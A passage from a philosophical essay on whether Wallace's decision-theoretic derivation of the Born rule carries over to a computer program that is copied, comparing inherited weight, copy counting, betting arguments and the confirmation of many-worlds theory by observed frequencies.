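| Axiom | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | Yes | The technician can send every copy the same reward. |
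| Branching availability | Partly | The technician can reward any fraction of the copies, such as two out of three, but can't give one copy a chosen weight. |
| Erasure | Yes | The technician can overwrite two copies with the same file. |
| Problem continuity | No | Nothing lies between making two copies and making three. |
| Ordering | Yes | A program needs consistent rankings as much as Alice does. |
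| Diachronic consistency | Doubtful | Wallace defends it by pointing to constant branching, and copying may be rare. |
| Microstate indifference | Yes | A program has no reason to care about exact voltages that leave its bits unchanged. |
| Branching indifference, read as copying indifference | Doubtful | The program can foresee, count and sometimes choose its copies. |
| State supervenience | Doubtful | There is a definite history of how the copies arose, and a program might care about it. |
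| Solution continuity | Partly | Small changes to rewards are possible, but small changes to the number of copies are not. |

The failures of continuity matter little. Wallace uses the continuity axioms mainly to exclude rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others, and to cover acts with infinitely many possible rewards. Neither problem arises in the case with three computers.

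### Reasons to be indifferent

Wallace defends branching indifference on the practical ground that branching never stops and nobody can keep track of it. His 2007 paper *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* states the underlying premise that a rational strategy must be one an agent can carry out, at least in some idealised sense. But a program can easily carry out a strategy that takes account of copying. In the two-step case the technician copies it only twice, it may have a say in whether this happens, and the extra machines can be detected from the electricity bill.

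Admittedly, a program may not know how often people will copy it in future. Araújo suggests that an inhabitant of Kent's universe should count only the successors it can foresee. Similarly, a grandparent might divide an inheritance according to how many children each of their own children has, without guessing how many great-grandchildren will follow. But if an operator constantly started and stopped thousands of copies of a program without telling it, the program would be in much the same position as Alice, and Wallace's practical argument would have some force.

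*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) rejects the practical argument even for branches. Alice might be able to influence how much branching occurs, for example by producing entropy faster. If she had to give up counting branches, she could still weight every possible result equally, so the difficulty of counting gives her no reason to use squared amplitudes. Which strategies are practical also has no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities. This last objection seems right about what Alice should believe, but it is weaker against a claim about her preferences, because a preference that could never affect any choice is hard to distinguish from no preference. The program can act on a preference about copying, so the practical argument fails for copies whether or not it fails for branches.

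On the uncertainty reading, Alice is certain of the same reward whether or not she branches. This argument doesn't depend on how often branching happens, so a program could reason the same way before someone copies it. However, the argument shows only that copying doesn't change what the program should expect to receive. The program may also care how many copies receive the reward, just as the parents of one happy child may want another.

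Araújo appeals to money instead. Suppose a program pays €11 for a game that makes two copies of it and gives each of them €10. Both copies end up €1 poorer, which Araújo regards as a sign of irrationality. But if the program wanted a second copy, it got one in return. A program that disliked copying might pay no more than €9 for the same game and refuse to sell it for less than €11. Araújo calls this irrational too, especially in theories where branching is unavoidable. But if nobody plays, which Araújo admits is the likely result, the program loses nothing.

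Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that Wallace leaves the concept of a reward ambiguous, and that the defence of branching indifference is circular if the agent's own indifference defines the rewards. The same problem arises for a program that would like to have a twin. If its rewards include everything it cares about, gaining a twin changes its reward, so the copying indifference axiom doesn't apply. If its rewards are only payments, the axiom applies, but it rules out the program's preference without giving a reason.

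Saunders thinks that branch counters can accept branching indifference and may even find it more compelling than others do. On Saunders's method of counting, the axiom only requires Alice to be indifferent to whether the same number of parts forms one distinguishable branch or several. In the classical equivalent, a technician would show different screens to machines that were already running. Copying indifference is a stronger requirement, because the technician also adds a machine.

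None of these arguments shows that a rational agent must be indifferent to being copied. A program can still be indifferent to extra copies as a matter of preference without making a mistake.

### When a program and its copy disagree

Wallace accepts that his case for diachronic consistency is weaker for copies than for Everettian branching. He says it is "arguably callous" but not irrational to make a copy of oneself and send it to do a dangerous or disagreeable task, even if one also takes steps to stop the copy from shirking. The agent wants the copy to do the task, but the copy, once made, would rather not. In Wallace's view, anyone who accepts a conflict like this no longer sees the copy as the same person. An agent can do that once, but not trillions of times a second, as branching would require.

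In a footnote, Wallace mentions Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which explores this idea, and remarks that the story is plausible only because the copy's actions can affect the original. Alice can't benefit from a successor's work on another branch. Classical copies therefore have a motive to exploit each other that successors on different branches lack. Classical copies can also settle the conflict, since one can pay another to do the unpleasant job.

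A program that constantly delegated work to its copies would have good reason to want diachronic consistency, because its plans would fail if the copies kept abandoning them. But that reason depends on how this program operates, so it doesn't apply to every program that is copied twice.

### A conflict between the axioms

A program might still accept both copying indifference and diachronic consistency because they seem attractive, but it would then run into a contradiction. The derivation below is original, although Wallace's 2005 paper contains a closely related one.

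Let V(m, n) be the value to the program, before any copying, of ending up with m copies that receive nothing and n copies that receive a reward.

1. The technician makes two copies, A and B, and only B receives the reward. This is worth V(1, 1).
2. The technician could go on to copy B, with both new copies keeping the reward. By copying indifference, B doesn't mind. By diachronic consistency, the original program doesn't mind either, so V(1, 1) = V(1, 2).
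3. The technician could copy A instead, and neither new copy would receive anything. By the same reasoning, V(1, 1) = V(2, 1).
4. Therefore V(1, 2) = V(2, 1).
5. But if there are three copies and only one has the reward, giving it to another copy helps that copy and harms nobody. So V(1, 2) is greater than V(2, 1).

The argument also uses ordering, to combine the equations, and dominance, the principle that helping one copy without harming any other is an improvement. Writing the value as V(m, n) assumes that only the final numbers matter, and therefore that it makes no difference how the copies arose (state supervenience) or which computers have the reward.

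In the 2005 paper, Wallace imagines a universe that branches but has no weights. A coin toss splits it in two, and a second toss splits the heads branch. By the symmetry argument, heads has a probability of 1/2. If the universe had instead split directly into the same three branches, heads would have a probability of 2/3. Yet once someone erases the irrelevant details, both routes end in the same state, so an agent should value a bet on heads equally in the two cases. Wallace concludes that no strategy satisfies all the axioms in this universe, and that rational life would be impossible there if branching were frequent. He notes that an inhabitant could avoid this conclusion by rejecting indifference to branching, and leaves closing this loophole "as an exercise for the reader". The loophole looks open for a program with three copies, because it has a definite number of copies and can act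 on a preference about them.

### How amplitudes remove the conflict

Now replace the two copies with two branches:

√(1/2) |no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |prize⟩.

If the branch with the prize splits evenly, the result is

√(1/2) |no prize⟩ + 1/2 |1; prize⟩ + 1/2 |2; prize⟩.

If the other branch splits instead, the result is

1/2 |1; no prize⟩ + 1/2 |2; no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |prize⟩.

Alice is indifferent between these two states, as the axioms require, because the prize has a total weight of 1/2 in both. To repeat step 5, we would give the prize to one more successor in the second state. The table shows why this no longer produces a contradiction.

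| State | Weights with the prize | Weights without it | Total weight of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize branch splits | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The other branch splits | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The other branch splits, and one more successor gets the prize | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The top and bottom rows both have two branches with the prize and one without, but they are different quantum states. Alice can prefer the bottom one without contradicting herself. If the branches were computers, each row would describe three machines, two with the prize and one without, and an engineer who examined them would find no difference between the two sets.

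### What each view gives up

Each view of copies avoids the contradiction by rejecting one of the assumptions that lead to it. In the table, the reward is worth 60 and a copy without it gets 0. The technician makes the copies in two steps.

| View | V(1, 1) | V(1, 2) | V(2, 1) | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weight | 30 | 30 | 30 | Only the final numbers matter |
| Copy counting, by average | 30 | 40 | 20 | Diachronic consistency |
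| Copy counting, by total | 60 | 120 | 60 | Copying indifference |
| Identical copies add nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 | Dominance |

Copy counting appears twice because giving every copy equal weight doesn't settle whether the program should care about their average reward or the total. The two versions agree if the number of copies is fixed, but differ when the program can influence that number. If the program cares about the average, B is indifferent to being copied, because the average of 60 and 60 is still 60, but the original program would give up some reward to have B copied. If it cares about the total, B wants the copying too, so there is no conflict. Araújo's rule is the average version. The total version avoids disagreement over time, but it needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero, because the zero determines whether adding a copy with no reward is good, bad or neither.

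If copies with the same reward stay identical, someone who thinks identical copies add nothing will always count one experience with the reward and one without it. On this view, rewarding a third copy makes that copy better off but doesn't improve the arrangement.

If weight follows the physical extent of the computation, cutting a machine in half leaves the total weight unchanged, but adding a machine increases it. On this view, the number of copies is not all that matters. But if the three machines are equally thick, anyone who holds the view must make the same choice as someone who counts copies.

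### The order of copying

Inherited weight preserves both copying indifference and diachronic consistency, so under it value must depend on history. Suppose three identical computers will end up running the program and only the first will receive a reward of 60. The first computer's share of the weight, and so the value of the arrangement, depends on how the technician makes the copies.

| Procedure | Share of the first computer | Value |
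|---|---|---|
| Make all three copies at once | 1/3 | 20 |
| Make two copies, then split the one without the reward | 1/2 | 30 |
| Make two copies, then split the one that leads to the first computer | 1/4 | 15 |

The program should therefore give up as much as 15 to get the second procedure instead of the third, even though both end with the same computers running the same program with the same reward. State supervenience rules out this preference. Wallace defends that axiom by arguing that there is no fact about exactly when each branching happened, but a technician can write down the time of every copying. So his defence doesn't show that a program would be irrational to care about the order.

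Wallace responded to the case of Elga's student by counting the process that assigns a subject as part of the reward. A program could likewise count its copying history as part of the reward, but then different copying procedures would lead to different rewards, and axioms that hold the rewards fixed would no longer apply.

A harder question is what counts as one copying step. Suppose the technician loads a saved file onto A and B, then loads a third machine before A or B starts running. If the third machine's data comes from the saved file, this looks like making three copies at once, and each gets 1/3. If it comes from B's memory, it looks like a second copying, and A gets 1/2. A program that follows inherited weight would have to assign different weights depending on which source the technician used, even though B's memory and the file contain exactly the same data.

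Wallace's 2005 paper raises another problem for weights of this kind. He imagines a universe in which each branch has a weight as an additional property, and a detector that displays it on a dial. None of the agent's successors would care what the dial showed, so it is hard to see why the agent should have cared beforehand. Wallace answers that in quantum mechanics nobody has a branch weight of their own, since we can always divide a branch more finely. Only events, such as the result being up, have weights. That answer isn't available for inherited weight, because a copy on a separate machine is a definite individual, and its weight would be a definite number that someone could work out from the technician's log.

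### Where substitution holds

The step from equal shares at each split to inherited weight relied on substitution, Deutsch's version of diachronic consistency. Araújo rejects substitution for universes in which the number of worlds grows. Suppose that in Kent's universe outcome 1 creates one world and outcome 2 creates two, and that the inhabitants press the button again only after outcome 2. There are then seven worlds, one with outcome 1, two with outcome 2 followed by 1, and four with outcome 2 twice. Their shares of the total are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but substitution gives 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. Araújo identifies the objective probability of an outcome with the proportion of worlds in which it occurs, so an agent who knows that proportion should bet accordingly, and substitution gives the wrong answer here.

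In quantum mechanics, Araújo derives substitution instead of assuming it. Take the quantum two-step case, with reward r for A, s₁ for B1 and s₂ for B2. The experimenter makes the second measurement only on B's branch, but could make it on A's branch too and ignore the result there. Araújo assumes that these are two ways of playing the same game. The second way has four results with equal amplitudes, two of which pay r, so the game is worth

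(r + r + s₁ + s₂)/4 = 1/2 × r + 1/2 × (s₁ + s₂)/2.

This is the value we get by replacing B's measurement with its average, as substitution requires.

With computers, the equivalent would be to copy A as well and ignore the difference between the two new copies. This would give the same formula, but with four computers instead of three. Copy counters hold that the extra run of A makes a difference, so this step would assume what they dispute. In Araújo's reversed simulation, A already occupies two of the four worlds, so the extra measurement on A's side only relabels existing worlds, and substitution follows from counting. Substitution is therefore not an independent argument for inherited weight, because applying it to copies already assumes that copying conserves some total.

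### Bets that every copy loses

Copy counters seem open to exploitation because they give up diachronic consistency, as in the pair of bets that Araújo takes from Sebens and Carroll. The table lists the amounts in euros.

| | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after the first copying | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Bet after the second copying | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first bet is fair if A and B are equally likely, and the second is fair if A, B1 and B2 are equally likely. A program that used inherited weight would value the second bet at −4/2 + 2/4 + 2/4 = −€1 and turn it down.

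Araújo replies that a program that foresees the second copying should use 1/3 for A from the start. Araújo also points out that a program that had accepted the first bet by mistake could see that the second would guarantee a loss, and refuse it. Bets that each look fair when offered can also guarantee a loss in a single world. Someone who thinks a coin is fair might accept a bet that pays €3 on heads and costs €3 on tails. If they later decide that tails has probability 2/3, they might also accept a bet that costs €4 on heads and pays €2 on tails. Together the two bets lose €1 whichever way the coin lands. Changing one's odds between bets is therefore risky, but that doesn't show that the new odds are wrong.

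In an appendix, Sebens and Carroll also deny that such bets refute counting. An agent that counts copies has consistent probabilities at any one time. After the first copying, the program gives probability 1/2 to being on B's side now and 1/2 to being there later. After the second copying, it gives 2/3 to being on B's side now and 2/3 to having been there all along. Only the change from 1/2 to 2/3 breaks Wallace's rule.

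Sebens and Carroll point out that Dr. Evil faces the same problem. Before the philosophers duplicate him, he can accept a bet that will eventually pay him $100 and cost the duplicate $300. This looks like a sure gain, since he knows he isn't the duplicate. Afterwards, when he can no longer be sure, he accepts a second bet that costs Dr. Evil $200 and pays the duplicate $200. Each of them ends up $100 poorer. Sebens and Carroll conclude that anyone who finds equal probabilities reasonable in this case must already deny that such losses prove irrationality.

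This argument is persuasive about beliefs, but the first bet attracts Dr. Evil only because he doesn't care about the duplicate. A program that cared equally about all its copies would refuse to win $100 for one copy if another lost $300 as a result. The example is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems for a program deciding how to provide for its copies.

The original bets can also turn out differently for copies on computers than for copies in branches. When B's branch splits, each new branch contains a bookmaker to whom B's successor owes €3. But if the technician copies B in a room with one bookmaker, the debt need not double, because B1 and B2 could each take on half of it. A would still lose €1, but B1 and B2 would each gain 50 cents, so there would no longer be a guaranteed loss. Whether copy counters lose money on every copy therefore depends partly on who inherits the debts.

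### Fixing the count in advance

Someone who assigns odds by counting could also keep them from shifting by deciding in advance when to count. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja compares two ways of doing this for branches. Local branch counting divides probability equally at each split, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the two-step case. Khawaja prefers indexed branch counting, which uses the number of branches that will exist when the agent observes the result.

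When the indexed rule is applied to copies, the probabilities depend on when a program checks whether it is A or B. If it checks before the second copying, it should give each a probability of 1/2, but if it waits until afterwards, it should give B's side 2/3. The rule is consistent over time, but like Araújo's reply, it requires the program to know how many copies there will be.

Khawaja defends the indexed rule by appealing to accuracy, measured by how far an agent's probabilities are from the truth when it makes the observation. Suppose A, B1 and B2 all give probability p to being on B's side. Their squared errors add up to

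2(1 − p)² + p²,

which is smallest when p is 2/3. But this sum counts each successor's error once. If we weight the errors by 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B1 and B2, the total is smallest when p is 1/2. So accuracy favours counting only if every successor's error matters equally, which a defender of inherited weight would deny.

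## Whether observed frequencies support any weighting of copies

Both arguments about rationality and the frequencies that physicists record support the Born rule. A program that had been through many rounds of copying would also have a record of what it had observed, and might learn from it how to weight its copies.

### A hundred measurements

Suppose Alice measures 100 electrons, each with weight 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. If each measurement makes one branch per result, she ends up with 2¹⁰⁰ branches, one for each possible sequence of results.

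| Number of ups | Share of the sequences | Share of the branch weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 1.8% | Almost 0 |
| 40 to 60 | 96.5% | 10% |
| More than 60 | 1.8% | 90% |

There are about 342 times as many sequences with 50 ups as with 67. But each sequence with 67 ups has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, times the weight of one with 50, so the sequences with 67 ups have far more total weight.

By naive branch counting, which ignores the amplitudes, Alice should expect about 50 ups, but experimenters find about 67. A record with exactly 67 ups is 363 times as probable under the Born rule as under naive counting. (Saunders's and Hanson's counts avoid this failure because they are meant to reproduce the Born rule.)

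### The problem when every sequence occurs

If only one sequence occurs, a record of 67 ups is evidence against a rule that predicts 50. On the Everett interpretation, every sequence occurs, including one with no ups. An Everettian might reply that most observers see about 67 ups, which the table shows is true only if "most" means most of the weight. If every sequence counts equally, most observers see about 50. The reply therefore assumes the measure that the frequencies were supposed to support.

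Kent concludes that Everettian theory does not explain our data, and so the data do not support it. Everettians can't say that all observers will see Born-rule frequencies, because many won't. They also can't say that a given observer probably will, unless they have already found a meaning for "probably".

Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing measurement with copying. Suppose someone knows they are about to be duplicated and that the duplicates will wake in different places. When a duplicate finds out where it is, it learns only its own location, because it already knew that someone would wake there. Adlam defends the principle that learning only one's own location should never change one's confidence in a theory about the world. If many worlds is true, an observer who sees a measurement result learns only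 which branch they are on. No result could then confirm many worlds over another theory that also allowed that result.

*Against Many Worlds* adds that a proportion does not by itself give a probability. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, nothing has a 43 per cent probability until someone draws a marble, and there is no such draw among branches. Every past sequence of results is also followed by every possible future sequence, so it is unclear why 67 ups so far should lead Alice to expect about 67 in the next hundred. The paper suggests that the same problems may affect all self-locating probabilities, which would include the probability of being a particular copy.

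### Everettian replies

One reply is that single-world theories have the same problem. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, imagine one enormous universe with 2^1,000,000 planets, all inhabited by copies of the same two people. Every day a new digit appears on a blackboard on each planet. Among planets with the same record so far, half get a 0 and half get a 1. A few planets end up with very misleading records, and nobody can be certain that their own planet isn't one of them. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud regard this as the ordinary problem of induction, which people overcome in practice by assuming that their data are typical.

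This is a good answer to the complaint that some observers will be misled. But the planets are all alike, so it seems natural to count them equally, and the example gives no reason to weight one branch 131,072 times as heavily as another.

*Does Probability Require a Single History?* fills this gap with its Born-rule postulate. Under this postulate, Alice's evidence is the sequence she records, not the fact that the sequence exists somewhere. Rival laws give that sequence different probabilities, so she can use it to compare the laws in the usual way. Kent likens adopting such a postulate to a scientist declaring that only people who agree with her matter, then announcing that they have confirmed her theory. The comparison seems unfair, because the postulate fixes the weights before Alice sees any results. If she recorded 50 ups, her record would count against the Born rule by about 361 to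 1.

Greaves, Myrvold and Wallace use decision theory instead. Suppose Alice is equally confident in two hypotheses, one on which up has weight 2/3 and one on which it has weight 1/2. She multiplies her confidence in each hypothesis by the weight it gives to each result:

| Hypothesis | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up has weight 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Up has weight 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

On this account, a rational agent bets according to these products. A successor who sees "up" discards the "down" column and rescales the rest, so her confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 4/7. She would do the same calculation for a coin that might be biased.

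Adlam objects that decision theory is about how to act, whereas scientists want to know what is true. If the weights are degrees of care, the products also combine Alice's confidence that a hypothesis is true with how much she cares about a successor. These are different things, because caring about the people in a possible world is no reason to believe that the world is real.

Adlam also argues that this method makes agents ever more confident that they are branching, because each new successor adds to the total. This happens if every successor gets the hypothesis's full probability, as in Schwarz's duplicating machine example. It need not happen with branch weights, because branching leaves their total unchanged.

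### Caring about successors and explaining data

Kent tests the decision-theoretic method in versions of the button universe. In one, each press of the button creates one universe with a 0 and one with a 1, and neither has any weight. The inhabitants wrongly believe that the two results have fixed weights and try to infer them from the frequencies. After 100 presses, those who have seen 90 zeros conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.9, and those who have seen 30 zeros conclude that it has a weight of about 0.3. Each group then calculates that histories like its own have nearly all the weight, and considers its theory confirmed.

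Kent then describes two universes in which there is some reason to give 0 three times the weight of 1. In the first, the simulators run three universes with a 0 for every one with a 1. After 100 presses, about 90 per cent of the universes contain at least 70 zeros, so most inhabitants infer roughly the right weights.

In the second case, the simulators run one universe of each kind but make every experience in the 0 universe three times as intense. They intensify memories too, so nobody notices. An agent might reasonably care three times as much about the successor who sees 0. But after 100 presses, fewer than 1 in 25,000 universes contain 70 or more zeros, so nearly all the inhabitants infer the wrong weights.

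Kent concludes that a weight can measure how much an agent should care about its successors without explaining what they observe. This is a strong objection to moving directly from Wallace's theorem to confirmation. It also means that even a convincing argument for how a program should divide rewards among its copies might not establish what the program should expect to remember.

### A law of large numbers for worlds

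Araújo connects weights with frequencies without mentioning what agents care about. Suppose a result occurs in a proportion p of worlds at each trial, and let f_N be its frequency in N independent trials. Then

proportion of worlds with |f_N − p| ≥ ε ≤ 2exp(−2Nε²).

With 1,000 trials and a margin ε of 0.05, the right-hand side is 2exp(−5), or about 0.013. The frequency is therefore within five percentage points of p in at least 98.6 per cent of worlds. The formula is the same as in the ordinary law of large numbers, but here it gives the proportion of worlds with unusual frequencies rather than the probability of getting them.

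The proof works for any measure under which the measure of a sequence is the product of the measures of its individual results. It does not require a definite number of worlds. Branch weight and naive counting both have this property. For Alice's electrons, p is 2/3 by weight and 1/2 by counting, and the theorem holds in both cases. Whichever measure we choose, most worlds according to that measure have frequencies that match it.

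Araújo accepts that the theorem can't identify the right measure for quantum mechanics. In Kent's universe we can find it by counting the worlds. For quantum mechanics, Araújo suggests inferring the measure from observed frequencies, so someone who observes Born-rule frequencies should bet on squared amplitude. This is sensible advice, but it depends on assuming that one's own world is typical by the right measure.

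### Ten rounds of copying

An original example shows how the same problem arises for classical copies. In each round, a technician splits every running copy of a program into A and B, then copies B once more. The copies remember whether they were A or B in each round, but not which of the two Bs they became. After ten rounds there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies.

If all copies count equally, B's average share of the remembered rounds is 2/3, because each round produces two Bs for every A. About 68 per cent of the copies remember being B in six, seven or eight rounds. Under inherited weight, the two Bs share half the weight in each round, so B's average share is 1/2. Araújo's theorem applies to both rules, with p equal to 2/3 for counting and 1/2 for inherited weight.

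Each copy can treat the two rules as rival hypotheses and compare the probabilities they give its own record. A particular record with k Bs has probability 2ᵏ/3¹⁰ under copy counting and 1/2¹⁰ under inherited weight.

| Rounds remembered as B | Rule the record favours | Number of copies | Share of copies | Share of inherited weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Inherited weight | 12,585 | 21% | 62% |
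| 6 to 10 | Copy counting | 46,464 | 79% | 38% |

A copy counter can point out that 79 per cent of the copies have records that support counting. A defender of inherited weight can reply that the copies whose records support inherited weight have 62 per cent of the weight. With more rounds, both majorities approach 100 per cent, so under each rule the typical copies have records that support that rule.

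The technician could collect all 59,049 records without settling the dispute, because the number of copies with each record is the same under both rules, which differ only in how much each copy should count. Physicists can't collect records from every branch, so they have to rely on the one sequence they have.

A copy's memories could still be evidence about what the technician did. Suppose a copy isn't sure whether the technician makes a second B in each round. Under copy counting, a long record with B in two-thirds of the rounds is evidence for the second B. Under inherited weight, that record isn't evidence either way, because the Bs have half the weight whether there are two of them or one. Kent's universe with three 0s for every 1 doesn't distinguish the two rules, because the simulators create all four universes in a single step and both rules therefore give 0 a weight of 3/4.

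### What the success of the Born rule supports

In the usual idealised picture, a laboratory measurement leaves one successor on each branch. This leaves no copies to divide or count, so if we weight the branches by squared amplitude, inherited weight and Sebens and Carroll's rule make the same predictions. Weighting by physical extent does too, if Alice's brain is the same size on every branch. We therefore can't use laboratory frequencies to choose between these rules.

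The observed frequencies are evidence against the principle that an agent's successors must always have equal weight because they are equally real. Anyone who weights copies equally needs a more specific reason, such as the copies' physical similarity.

An experiment could distinguish between the rules by linking the number of copies to a quantum result. Suppose that in each round a measurement with equal amplitudes shows A or B on a screen, and the technician doubles the number of copies only after B. After ten rounds, there are 59,049 copies spread over 1,024 branches of equal weight, each containing one technician. The technician should expect about five Bs by the Born rule. The programs should expect six or seven by Sebens and Carroll's rule, although they see the same screen as the technician.

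The technician would expect five Bs in the log whichever rule is right for the programs, so even this experiment would not give the technician evidence for either rule. If the log does show five Bs, the programs in that room could treat the result as evidence against counting, but most copies, counted equally, are in rooms where B came up more often.

The success of the Born rule might still support, by analogy, a rule for weighting copies, but that depends on why the Born rule holds. If it holds because branching preserves a total that rational agents must respect, inherited weight is the closest classical counterpart, though copying has no such total to preserve. If branch weight is a count of equal parts, the analogy favours counting copies. If the self-locating derivations are right, the same principle gives branches their Born weights and copies equal weights. All three explanations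 predict the same laboratory frequencies, so choosing between them requires other arguments.

### Evidence that something exists at all

Frequencies may not be the only relevant evidence. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, considers the possibility that life is extremely unlikely to arise in any one history of the universe. If only one history is real, the existence of life is surprising. If many worlds is true, some branch contains life even if all such branches together have very little weight.

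The obvious objection is that this makes confirmation too easy, because every strange result also occurs on some branch. Baxter accepts that Born weight determines what a typical observer should expect to see, but says that Born measure "does not obviously exhaust the evidential question" about why life exists at all. The argument works only if life is rare and its existence is evidence, rather than something any observer must take for granted. It also fits poorly with Baxter's later paper, *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, which takes an observer's evidence to be their own record, not the existence of that record somewhere.

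Even if the argument succeeds, it supports the existence of many successors rather than a way of weighting them. In the ten-round example, exactly one copy remembers being A every time. If the technician had instead tossed a fair coin in each round to decide between A and B, without copying the program, the chance of that record would have been only 1 in 1,024. On Baxter's approach, such a record might therefore be evidence of copying. But copy counting and inherited weight both imply that a copy with this record exists, so the record can't help us choose between them.
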